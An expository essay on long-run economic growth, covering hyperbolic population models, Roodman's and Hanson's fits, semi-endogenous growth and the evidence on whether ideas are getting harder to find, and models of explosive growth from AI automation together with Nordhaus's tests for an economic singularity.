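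In 2000, the economists Oded Galor and David Weil gave a different reason for the fall in births. In their account, as David Roodman describes it in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), how fast technology is changing matters more than how advanced it is. Rapid change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Population growth speeds up technological change until it is fast enough to make large families less attractive, which ends the loop. Kremer instead attributed the end of the loop to wealth.

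*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. Higher output no longer led to more people, which removed one link of the feedback loop. The other link, from more people to more ideas, may well have survived, since nothing about the demographic transition implies that more researchers would produce fewer ideas.

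### Fitting curves to the long record

The electrical engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had found the hyperbolic pattern in 1960, more than thirty years before Kremer's paper and without any economics. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to world population over the previous two thousand years and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They used 24 estimates, the latest from 1958, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

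They reasoned that a population should grow exponentially if individuals multiply without affecting one another. Two separate groups that each grow by 1 percent a year still grow by 1 percent when you count them together. But people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions. If copying matters more, a larger population grows by a higher percentage each year.

Time's report on the paper, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, made clear that von Foerster did not mean the date literally. The forecast was nevertheless fairly accurate for a while, and Willms notes that world population was slightly ahead of the curve in 1994. But the population growth rate had by then been falling for a quarter of a century, so the closeness of the fit was not evidence that the process behind the curve was still operating. As of December 2026, the predicted date has passed and world population is about 8.3 billion.

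World output followed a similar path, because for most of history it was population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a popular account, plots how long the world economy took to double and finds a nearly straight line heading toward the early twenty-first century, until the trend breaks. Such charts look neat partly because their horizontal axis counts years back from an arbitrary date near the present on a logarithmic scale.

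The economist Robin Hanson divided the same history into separate stages. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats it as a succession of economies, or "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. The version of May 2000 gives these figures:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
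| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But it also would be expected to fit better, because it has more adjustable parameters.

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If that happened again, Hanson calculates, output would double every one to three weeks, and the change might come within a century. A doubling every two weeks would multiply output 67 million times in a year. Hanson gets this range from only three past jumps, the earliest from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. The industrial mode has also grown more slowly than the model implied. Its modeled doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12 percent a year, and the world economy should have been approaching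 that rate by 2020, but growth has averaged 3.4 percent since 2000.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

The most careful statistical work is Roodman's, done for Open Philanthropy. It covers gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form, the equation is:

growth of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP, s sets the overall speed, and δ represents a steady loss or gain, such as capital wearing out. B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average. If B is 1 and the other terms are small, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's equation for population.

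Roodman's model includes random shocks because bad luck has lasting effects. A plague that kills potential inventors, for example, lowers growth afterwards as well as at the time. Kremer's regressions added a separate error to each observation, whereas in Roodman's model every shock affects all later growth. As a result, the simulated histories vary enormously. In one of twenty simulations that start in 10,000 BC, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000.

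Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Starting from actual GWP in 2019, the median year for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years at 95 percent confidence. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. The 16-year margin reflects only how precisely the data determine the median. It doesn't include the spread of dates that random shocks would produce or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

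The model shows clear signs of being wrong, or at least incomplete. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and used it to simulate the next 120 years. Actual GWP in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. The same exercise put 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile, while observations since 1990 were all low. If the shocks were random, highs and lows would not cluster like this. The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the curve predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

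### Weak data and sudden jumps

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. But a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a steady acceleration that began with farming.

Much of this argument is about the data. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Most of Kremer's figures up to 1900 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane, in *We do not know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2023), calls many of the atlas's estimates little more than guesses and considers statistical results based on them unreliable. The other long series offer little independent support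 because Roodman used the same atlas, and so did Angus Maddison for most dates before 1500 (What We Owe the Future, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, 2023).

Kremer's own tables show how large the errors could be. The main series puts world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while another source in the appendix puts it at 86.5 million. Smaller differences can also change whether growth appears to accelerate. In the main series, population grows by 0.038 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then to 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, growth slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 percent a year. Kremer's appendix includes an even higher estimate for the year 1, 300 million.

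Kremer anticipated part of this criticism and argued that random errors would hide the pattern rather than create it. If an estimate for one date is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. This defence is sound for random errors, but Guinnane argues that the errors are not random, because McEvedy and Jones often inferred population from how well they thought an economy was doing.

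Better data might not settle the matter, because a single jump can look like a smooth acceleration in a regression. If a population did not grow at all until 1700 and then grew by 2 percent a year, large populations would coincide with fast growth. The estimated scale effect would be positive, even though growth never accelerated after the jump. The hypothesis therefore has to be tested on the years before the industrial revolution. In comments under the post, Garfinkel reports that with data starting in 10,000 BC, the estimated effect is not clearly above zero until the series reaches about 1750. Kremer, who started a million years ago and gave long periods more weight, found a significant effect by 4000 BC. The data are probably too limited to give an answer, since the result depends so much on the starting date and the weights.

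Garfinkel also has doubts about the theory. The model probably gives innovation too much credit for growth before modern times. And with a more recent estimate of one key parameter, it may no longer predict hyperbolic growth at all. How much this can matter is easy to see from diminishing returns to research, β, which measures how quickly further ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Kremer's basic equation sets β to zero. With diminishing returns, the equation for technology becomes:

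growth of A = g × P × A^(−β)

As long as income stays at subsistence, A is proportional to P^m, so population growth is proportional to P^(1 − βm). If land's share, m, is one third, growth accelerates only when β is below 3. Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1 for the modern United States, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which would just rule out acceleration. But Kremer also considers a version with capital in which land's share is 0.1. With the same β, the exponent is then about 0.7, and growth accelerates strongly. Nobody knows whether an estimate of β based on modern research applies to ancient farming societies.

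Roodman replied in comments under Garfinkel's post that much of the post tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). Any positive B is enough for a future explosion, though a smaller B delays it. When growth starts at 3 percent a year, the equation without shocks reaches infinity after 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55 and 333 years if B is 0.1. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero is the more important question.

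This reply corrects the test, but it does not improve the early data, and a single jump would also produce a positive B. Roodman also argued that a history of jumps would not rule out another one, as Hanson's forecast shows. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, added in the same discussion that a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters and fits the period after 1500 badly, because growth rose gradually in that period. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. The record does seem ambiguous. Growth was clearly faster after farming spread than before, and faster again after industrialisation, but the estimates are too poor to show whether it also rose steadily in between.

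### From historical curves to AI

The fitted curves are a poor guide to timing. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median projected date for infinite output was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047.

The date keeps moving because actual growth is far below the curve. Without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate on such a curve is 1 divided by B times the number of years left. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019, this gives 6.5 percent, about twice actual world growth that year. For the end of 2026 it gives about 9 percent. Growth on the curve passes 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, around 2040. Anyone who expects 30 percent growth by then because of the historical fit has to explain why growth would return to a path it left decades ago.

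AI is one possible explanation, but it does not come from Roodman's fit, because his equation includes only the size of the economy, not people or machines. Kremer's model does describe a mechanism, but one link in it broke when higher output stopped leading to more people. AI could replace that link if firms could use their profits to build machines that invent things. Whether those machines would speed up growth depends on how well they do research and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and ancient population estimates contain almost no information about either.

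The curves also do worst at describing growth in output per person at the economic frontier. Before 1800, gross world product (GWP) grew mainly because there were more people, and that kind of acceleration left the average person about as poor as before. Roodman tried the same equation on output per person in France, which he used to represent the frontier, and it fitted so badly that in the median simulation output per person becomes infinite before 6600 BC.

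The long record is more useful as a reason not to treat 2 percent annual growth as a constant. World output grew by well under 0.1 percent a year on average before 1500 and has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. These averages hold whether growth sped up smoothly or suddenly. Roodman also shows that steady growth is hard to produce in a model where output feeds back into every input, including technology and population. Growth in such a model tends to keep accelerating or to collapse. Standard models get a constant rate by assuming that some input, usually population or technology, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

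If AI made research effort depend on output again, that assumption would become harder to defend. But growth would not necessarily explode. In one of Roodman's simulations, output starts to take off, then falls to almost nothing as production uses up natural resources.

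## Why growth in rich countries has stayed near 2 percent

In standard models, growth stays constant because some input grows steadily. For the past thirty years, the leading candidate for that input has been research effort. If this is right, the 2 percent growth rate reflects how fast rich countries have been adding researchers, and growth could speed up if they found a way to add research effort much faster.

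### Why ideas give increasing returns

A firm can double its output by building a second factory with identical machines and the same number of workers. Both factories can use the same design, so the firm doesn't have to invent its product again. Doubling the physical inputs is therefore enough to double output, and improving the design as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It follows from ideas being non-rival, which Kremer's population model also relied on.

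Jones (2022) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that income per person depends on the number of machines per person and on the total number of ideas, rather than ideas per person. More people looking for ideas can therefore make everyone richer.

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer built this into a model in which firms pay for research because they expect to profit from it. Its central equation is:

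growth of A = c × R

A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers and c is how productive each one is. Output per person rises in proportion to A, so it grows at the same rate. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, doubling their number raises growth to 4 percent permanently. Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, considered whether research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, but saw no sign of it in recent history (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*).

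Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen many times over while growth had not risen. Under Romer's equation, American growth should have risen in proportion to the number of researchers.

### Growth with diminishing returns to research

Jones's solution was to let ideas become harder to find:

growth of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here β is the measure of diminishing returns introduced with Kremer's model. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because some of them repeat each other's work. Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 gives Romer's equation.

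For growth to stay constant, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, that means λ × growth of R = β × growth of A. Rearranging gives:

long-run growth of A = λ × growth of R / β

In what economists call semi-endogenous models, growth comes from research that people choose to do, but it needs ever more research to continue. Growth therefore depends on how fast research input grows, not on how large it is. A country can raise the share of its people who do research, but not above 100 percent, so eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

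Suppose β is 3.1 and nobody duplicates anyone's work. If research input grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1 / 3.1, or 0.32 percent a year. If research input grows by 4 percent a year, long-run growth is 1.29 percent. If research input growth rose from 1 to 4 percent, economic growth would take about 40 years to get halfway to its new rate, because the larger research effort has to build up.

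By contrast, a one-time increase in research has an immediate effect that fades. The table shows what happens when the number of researchers suddenly doubles in an economy growing at 1 percent a year. In the semi-endogenous version, β is 3 and research input grows by 3 percent a year before and after the jump.

| Years after the doubling | Growth in Romer's model | Output compared with no doubling | Growth in the semi-endogenous model | Output compared with no doubling |
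|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | same | 2% | same |
| 14 | 2% | +15% | 1.5% | +10% |
| 50 | 2% | +65% | 1.1% | +21% |
| 100 | 2% | +172% | 1.0% | +25% |

In the semi-endogenous model, the doubling has only a level effect, of at most 26 percent. How long growth stays elevated depends heavily on β. Jones calculates that with a β of 0.2, growth would take about 200 years to fall halfway back to its earlier rate, so for several generations the economy would behave much as it does in Romer's model.

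### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the effective number of researchers, estimated as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. This ratio is constant in Romer's model, but the paper found that it had fallen sharply for the US economy as a whole since the 1930s, because research effort rose more than twentyfold while total factor productivity (TFP) growth was flat or declining.

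Bloom and his colleagues also studied individual products, and found research productivity falling nearly everywhere they looked, including in research to raise crop yields and to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. They did this partly to answer a defence of Romer's approach, which is that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product might stay the same. Research productivity could then be constant for each product even though it fell for the economy as a whole.

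Jones's review converts several of these results into values of β. The last column follows from the definition of β, assuming no duplication.

| Area | β | Research needed for the next 1 percent gain, once the technology has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Whole US economy | about 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | about 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

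Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, since doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chips have by far the lowest β in the table, because that rise in research effort is small compared with the improvement in chips. Chip density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, a roughly millionfold increase. Corn yields improved far less for each increase in research.

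A percentage gain may also be the wrong standard for judging whether research is getting harder. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, questions it because adding 1 percent to an advanced technology is a bigger step than adding 1 percent to a primitive one. The objection has some force for chips. When β is below 1, each researcher adds more in absolute terms as the technology advances, and chip researchers today add far more transistors than their predecessors did. But when β is 3, even a step of fixed size takes more and more research.

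The value of β for the whole economy is uncertain because economists disagree about how to measure the two growth rates it depends on. With λ set to 1, β is the growth rate of research input divided by the growth rate of technology. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, put research growth at 4.2 percent a year and the growth of ideas at 1.61 percent, which implies a β of 2.6. Official figures leave out much of what might count as research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. If the true input grew more slowly than the measured one, β is lower.

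These data also cannot separate β from duplication (λ), because for any given growth of research input, long-run growth depends only on the ratio of the two. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the same history implies a β of about 2.3 instead of 3.1, and the growth forecast does not change.

### Later evidence on patents and returns

A more basic objection is that Bloom and his colleagues did not observe ideas directly. They measured research and productivity, and attributed any weakening of the link between them to a shortage of ideas. Fort and her colleagues used Census Bureau records on all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 to examine separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

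Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. Firms' patenting also became more responsive to their research budgets. A 10 percent larger budget went with about 2.6 percent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 percent more at the end. The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. But the part of firms' growth not explained by their patents, size and age declined from the 1990s on.

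Earlier studies may have reached more pessimistic conclusions because of the firms they covered. Patents per research dollar fell among publicly listed companies, but innovation has moved elsewhere, and manufacturers' share of the most original patents dropped from 73 to 12 percent.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that we are running out of inventions, but they do not show that β is zero. Patents cover only some of the ideas in an economy. More importantly, β concerns percentage growth in the stock of ideas. If a fixed number of researchers produced the same number of equally useful ideas every year, inventing would not have become harder in the usual sense, but the stock would grow by a smaller percentage each year. This corresponds to a β of 1 in the semi-endogenous equation. Fort and her colleagues acknowledge that their estimates concern the flow of new patents,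 which can rise without raising the growth rate of the stock. But they also find that the total stock of US patents has grown faster over time, though with large swings.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) suggests a different reason why more research has not led to more growth. An earlier version, a Census Bureau working paper covering US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, finds that the return to a firm's own research has risen sharply. But it also finds that competitors' research has become more effective, so each innovation becomes obsolete sooner. A firm can therefore earn a high return on research that mostly replaces a rival's product, while industry-wide productivity rises much less.

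The dispute affects how much AI could speed up growth. If ideas are scarce because each researcher finds fewer of them, a vast supply of machine researchers is the obvious remedy, as the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out. If the obstacle comes after the invention, machine researchers would help less. The group employs one of Fort's co-authors, Nathan Goldschlag, so this is not independent support for their findings. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* likewise suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Under either explanation, the United States has needed more and more research to keep productivity growing at roughly the same rate. For predicting growth, a β of about 3 is a fair summary of that experience, even if "harder to find" misdescribes the cause.

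### Where past growth came from

If long-run growth depends on population growth, 2 percent looks too high. With β at 3 and population growing by 1 percent a year, the equation gives about 0.3 percent. Jones reconciles the two by dividing US growth since the 1950s into its sources:

| Source | Percentage points of growth a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in paid work | 0.2 |
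| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Extra capital does not appear separately because the ratio of capital to output barely changed. Capital grew, but mainly because output did.

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or slightly less than a year per decade. An extra year raises a worker's pay by about 5 to 7 percent, so schooling added roughly half a percent a year. The share of Americans in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent, mainly because more women took jobs.

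Better use of talent means people moved into work that suited them as discrimination fell. One study estimates that falling barriers for women and Black Americans added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. Jones uses that figure but calls it very uncertain, since other research suggests American manufacturing has become worse at putting resources where they are most productive.

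The remaining percentage point of growth comes from ideas. Jones divides it between research intensity and population by assuming that each 1 percent of extra research input adds a third of a percent to output per person, which matches a β of 3. Employment growth of 1 percent a year then accounts for 0.3 points, and the rising share of workers in research accounts for 0.7. Some studies of immigration find a much stronger effect of population, with values between 0.7 and 1.3 instead of one third. Jones suspects that these studies partly capture activity moving between regions. If their values held for the country as a whole, long-run growth would be at least twice his estimate.

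Every source of growth except population growth has a ceiling. Years of schooling are limited by the length of a life, and the share of people who work or do research cannot exceed 100 percent. Removing barriers to talent stops adding to growth once the barriers are gone. Better training cannot replace growth in the number of researchers indefinitely, because twenty years of education raises a researcher's productivity by a fixed amount. All these changes raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. They looked like steady growth because they were large and took many decades.

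Some of these sources of growth have already faded. American schooling has levelled off for recent generations. Without the contributions of schooling and rising employment, Jones's total would be 1.3 percent, which happens to be the US growth rate since 2000. The number of US researchers grew by 3.4 percent a year in 1981–2003 but by only 2.1 percent in 2003–2018. In the rich countries of the OECD together, growth in the number of researchers fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent a year. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, though some Chinese research is still catching up with the frontier.

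In Jones's model, growth falls to 0.3 percent a year once all the temporary sources run out. Those sources could last a long time, because many more people could become researchers. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people were doing research when Jones wrote, and if development in China, India and elsewhere tripled the number of researchers, output per person would eventually be 44 percent higher. Women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors in 2016, and by one estimate, removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth for a century.

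Falling populations would be worse than slow growth. Birth rates in rich countries as a group are already below the level that keeps a population stable. If the number of researchers shrinks by a constant percentage each year, total knowledge in the model never rises above a fixed limit:

highest possible A = A today × (1 + β × g / (λ × η))^(1/β)

Here g is the growth rate of ideas today and η is the rate at which the number of researchers falls. If β is 3, λ is 1, and g and η are both 1 percent, the limit is 4^(1/3) times today's level, or 59 percent above it. Living standards would stagnate while the population dwindled. Jones calls this the "empty planet" scenario, after a book on population decline. Human population growth therefore can't be relied on to sustain 2 percent growth for another century, and growth slows in these models without some new source of research effort.

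### Whether something holds growth at 2 percent

In the semi-endogenous account, growth stayed near 2 percent because research input grew steadily while schooling and employment rose. No economic law requires the next century to repeat this pattern. Jones (2023) made the same argument to central bankers at their annual Jackson Hole meeting in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*.

In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, credits these models with explaining both the acceleration before fertility fell and the steady growth since. As evidence, he says that frontier economies grow by about 3 percent a year, on the order of their population growth. That match is loose, since population growth accounts for only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of growth in Jones's own figures. The models therefore explain why growth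 stopped accelerating much better than they explain why it settled at 2 percent.

The accounting also does not explain why growth has been so steady. Schooling, women's employment, research budgets and discrimination changed for different reasons and at different times. If nothing connects them, it is a remarkable coincidence that their effects kept adding up to about the same total. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, with no matching fall in the growth of output per person, and finds no theory of constant growth as simple as the theory of acceleration. Some stabilising force missing from the models may pull growth back towards 2 percent, and if so, it might also pull back growth driven by AI.

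Part of the answer to Roodman's puzzle is that countries use each other's inventions, so the relevant number is researchers worldwide, not just Americans. The semi-endogenous model also contains a stabilising force. Growth slows when knowledge runs ahead of research effort, because new ideas become harder to find, and recovers when knowledge falls behind, because they become easier to find. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions such an economy reaches steady growth from any starting point. If ideas get harder to find fast enough and old knowledge also goes out of date, the economy can instead swing between periods of high and low innovation. The paper presents these swings as a theoretical possibility, not a description of any real economy.

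This force steadies growth at whatever rate research input supports, so it would not keep growth at 2 percent if research input began growing much faster. Some other force would have to do that. For example, people might work and invent less as they get richer, or firms might be able to absorb only so much change in a year. The historical evidence for such a force is limited. US growth in output per hour has ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent over periods of fifteen years or more, so any such force still allows considerable variation, and growth in the leading economy rose in the early nineteenth century.

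Steadily growing inputs therefore seem the better explanation, but no rich country has ever increased its research fast enough, for long enough, to test this well. Research input has grown by roughly 4 percent a year for most of the past century. If it grew by 20 percent a year, a β of 3.1 would imply long-run growth of about 6.5 percent, while a strong stabilising force would keep growth close to 2 percent.

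## What happens when machines replace workers in production

AI could speed up growth even without new ideas, by ending the shortage of workers that now causes diminishing returns to extra machines.

Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output each year and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear. If its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, investment adds 8 percent to capital each year, so capital grows by 3 percent after wear. But with a capital share of one third, and no change in labour or technology, output grows by only 1 percent. Capital keeps outgrowing output until it is worth 4 years of output. All investment then goes into replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. By then capital has doubled, but output is only 26 percent higher. Investing 40 percent instead would raise the eventual gain in output to 79 percent, but growth would still stop.

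### When output is proportional to capital

Machines that could do every job would not need people to work with them. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, so output would be proportional to capital, and growth would be:

growth of output = s / v − d

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, d is the share of capital that wears out each year, and v is the value of the capital stock in years of output. In other words, v is how long the machines take to produce their own value. With d at 5 percent, the formula gives:

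| Capital stock, in years of output | Growth with 20% saving | Growth with 50% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 95% |

Economists call this the AK model because output equals A times capital, K, where A is a constant that represents output per unit of capital (1/v), not TFP. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay, identifies the model as the main basis for forecasts of explosive growth.

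The American economy is close to the top row. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put US capital at $70 trillion, or about 2.4 years of output. If machines took over all work and this ratio stayed the same, growth would no longer run into diminishing returns, but it would be only about 3 percent a year, which is nowhere near explosive. Growth of 30 percent with 20 percent saving would require a capital stock worth only about seven months of output. The effect of full automation therefore depends on how cheaply and quickly machines can make more machines.

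### Why Trammell and Korinek expect faster growth

Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that automating production alone "would dramatically raise the growth rate", unless people save almost nothing or machines reproduce very slowly. The 3 percent growth in the example fits the second exception. A, which they describe as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, is 0.4 in that case, compared with 2 when growth is 35 percent.

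Even the slow economy would accelerate if machines kept improving. Suppose A starts at 0.4 and rises by 2 percent a year. Output then grows by 5 percent a year at first, 13 percent after 35 years and 29 percent after 70. That would be a sustained acceleration, though growth would take about 70 years to become explosive.

The ratio of capital to output in the United States has barely changed since the 1950s, which gives little reason to assume that A would rise. Trammell and Korinek argue that automation would change inventors' incentives. While labour is scarce, inventors profit most from making workers more productive. Once machines can do the work, they would profit more from making machines cheaper or more productive. This is plausible, but no economy has been in a position to test it. Trammell and Korinek also consider a fixed input such as land, which would stop the growth rate from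 rising without limit. If land earned 5 percent of income, long-run growth would still be more than ten times as high as without automation.

Full automation might not require cheaper robots. In one model, the price of a robot never changes, but ordinary growth raises wages until a robot costs less than a worker. Slow progress in robotics would then delay full automation but not prevent it, as long as someone could build, at some price, machines that can do all human work.

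Growth could accelerate even if machines didn't replace every worker. If machines did all the work of making machines, capital could grow by 35 percent a year while people still taught children and cut hair. Consumption would grow more slowly, by about 12 percent a year if capital had a one-third share in producing consumer goods and σ were 1. With σ below 1, the productivity of human workers would limit consumption growth further.

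### Three ways growth could become explosive

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth, all of which treat AI workers as something firms can buy more of.

One is a feedback loop through technology. Output pays for machines and research, and both raise output. Let b be the exponent on capital in the production function, so that doubling capital multiplies output by 2^b. Growth is hyperbolic if:

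λ/β + b > 1

β again measures diminishing returns to research, and λ allows for duplicated effort. Bloom and his colleagues' estimates imply that λ/β is about 0.32. With b at one third, as it is today, the sum of λ/β and b is 0.65 and growth does not explode. If machines did all the work, b would be close to 1, above the 0.68 needed for growth to explode. The equation also assumes that output can be turned directly into research effort, and so that machines can do research in addition to production.

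Erdil and Besiroglu next argue that once AI can do the work, growth could accelerate without further new technology. They estimate that hardware matching the human brain's computing power costs about $15,000 per worker. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year with a saving rate of about 20 percent. That saving rate ignores wear, and would have to be 40 percent if equipment lost 30 percent of its value a year. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain. If it were ten times higher, explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices, but the price of computing hardware was halving about every 2.5 years.

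A less obvious assumption is that AI workers can largely take the place of other equipment. By the paper's figures, American workers have about $420,000 of capital each. In the model's fastest-growing mix, a $15,000 AI worker has only about $6,400 of other equipment. The model allows this because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) at 1, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu elsewhere cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87. With σ at 0.5 and the same prices, growth would be about 11 percent a year instead of 30. That would still be extraordinary, but cheap computing would not be enough to make growth explosive.

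Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument is that automation could cause a very large one-time rise in output (a level effect). Suppose people still have to do 10 percent of tasks, and σ between tasks is 0.5. Production is then like a process in which each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Automation makes nine-tenths of the steps almost instantaneous. Everyone then works on the remaining tenth, which goes ten times faster, so the whole process takes a hundredth of the time and output rises 100-fold. If that rise took ten years, output would grow 58 percent a year, but if it took fifty, only about 10 percent. The calculation assumes almost unlimited machine input for the automated tasks, and they consider it their least robust argument. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

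### Nordhaus's tests

If machines were starting to take over production, some signs should appear in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined a singularity as the point where growth passes 20 percent a year.

In his model, capital improves rapidly while labour stays fixed or grows slowly, and the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. Labour limits growth if σ is below 1, however good computers become. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent and growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeds the highest rate shown on the chart after about 70 years.

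| What the test looked for | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| A rising capital share of income | Yes: up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| A faster rise in capital relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
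| A rising share of information technology in capital | Yes, but more than 100 years from dominance |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use computers | No broad rise |

Growth in the simulation passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. If the share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. In the version published in 2021, Nordhaus also tested for rapidly falling capital prices and faster wage growth and found neither, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter there objected that the tests rely on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

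The projected date is the weakest part, because it is based on extending a straight line from a period when no machine could do most human work, and Nordhaus's own simulation does not follow a straight line. The tests are good evidence that computers had not begun to accelerate growth by 2014, but little evidence of what more capable machines would do.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a version of the tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* found "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of 1 July 2026. Six of its twelve indicators were neutral, including growth in output, TFP and labour productivity. Four gave mild evidence of transformation, including real interest rates and electricity generation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence.

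The lab rates evidence as "strong" by comparing recent data with simulations that hold each indicator's earlier trend flat from 2010. A share that kept rising as before can therefore count as strong evidence, and the lab describes both of these indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. The data firm Haver Analytics, using figures up to early 2026, likewise says that the steep fall in labour's share that many people expect from AI has not happened yet.

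The lab dropped Nordhaus's test, which uses the ratio of capital to output, because growth driven by machines could eventually lower that ratio. In the AK model, for example, growth is fastest when the ratio is lowest. A more direct indicator is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the supply chain. If the share reached 100 percent, machines would be making electronics without any human labour. It has been flat or slightly falling.

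### Machines that learn from production

Growth can also explode without the rise in σ above 1 that Nordhaus's model requires. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Machines get better at a task as they accumulate data on it, and that data is a by-product of production. Call-centre recordings, for example, can train a system that answers calls.

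With a fixed stock of capital, machines replace workers slowly. They may take over some tasks quickly, but the share of tasks left to people falls according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. People keep the last tasks because machines could do them only at a higher cost.

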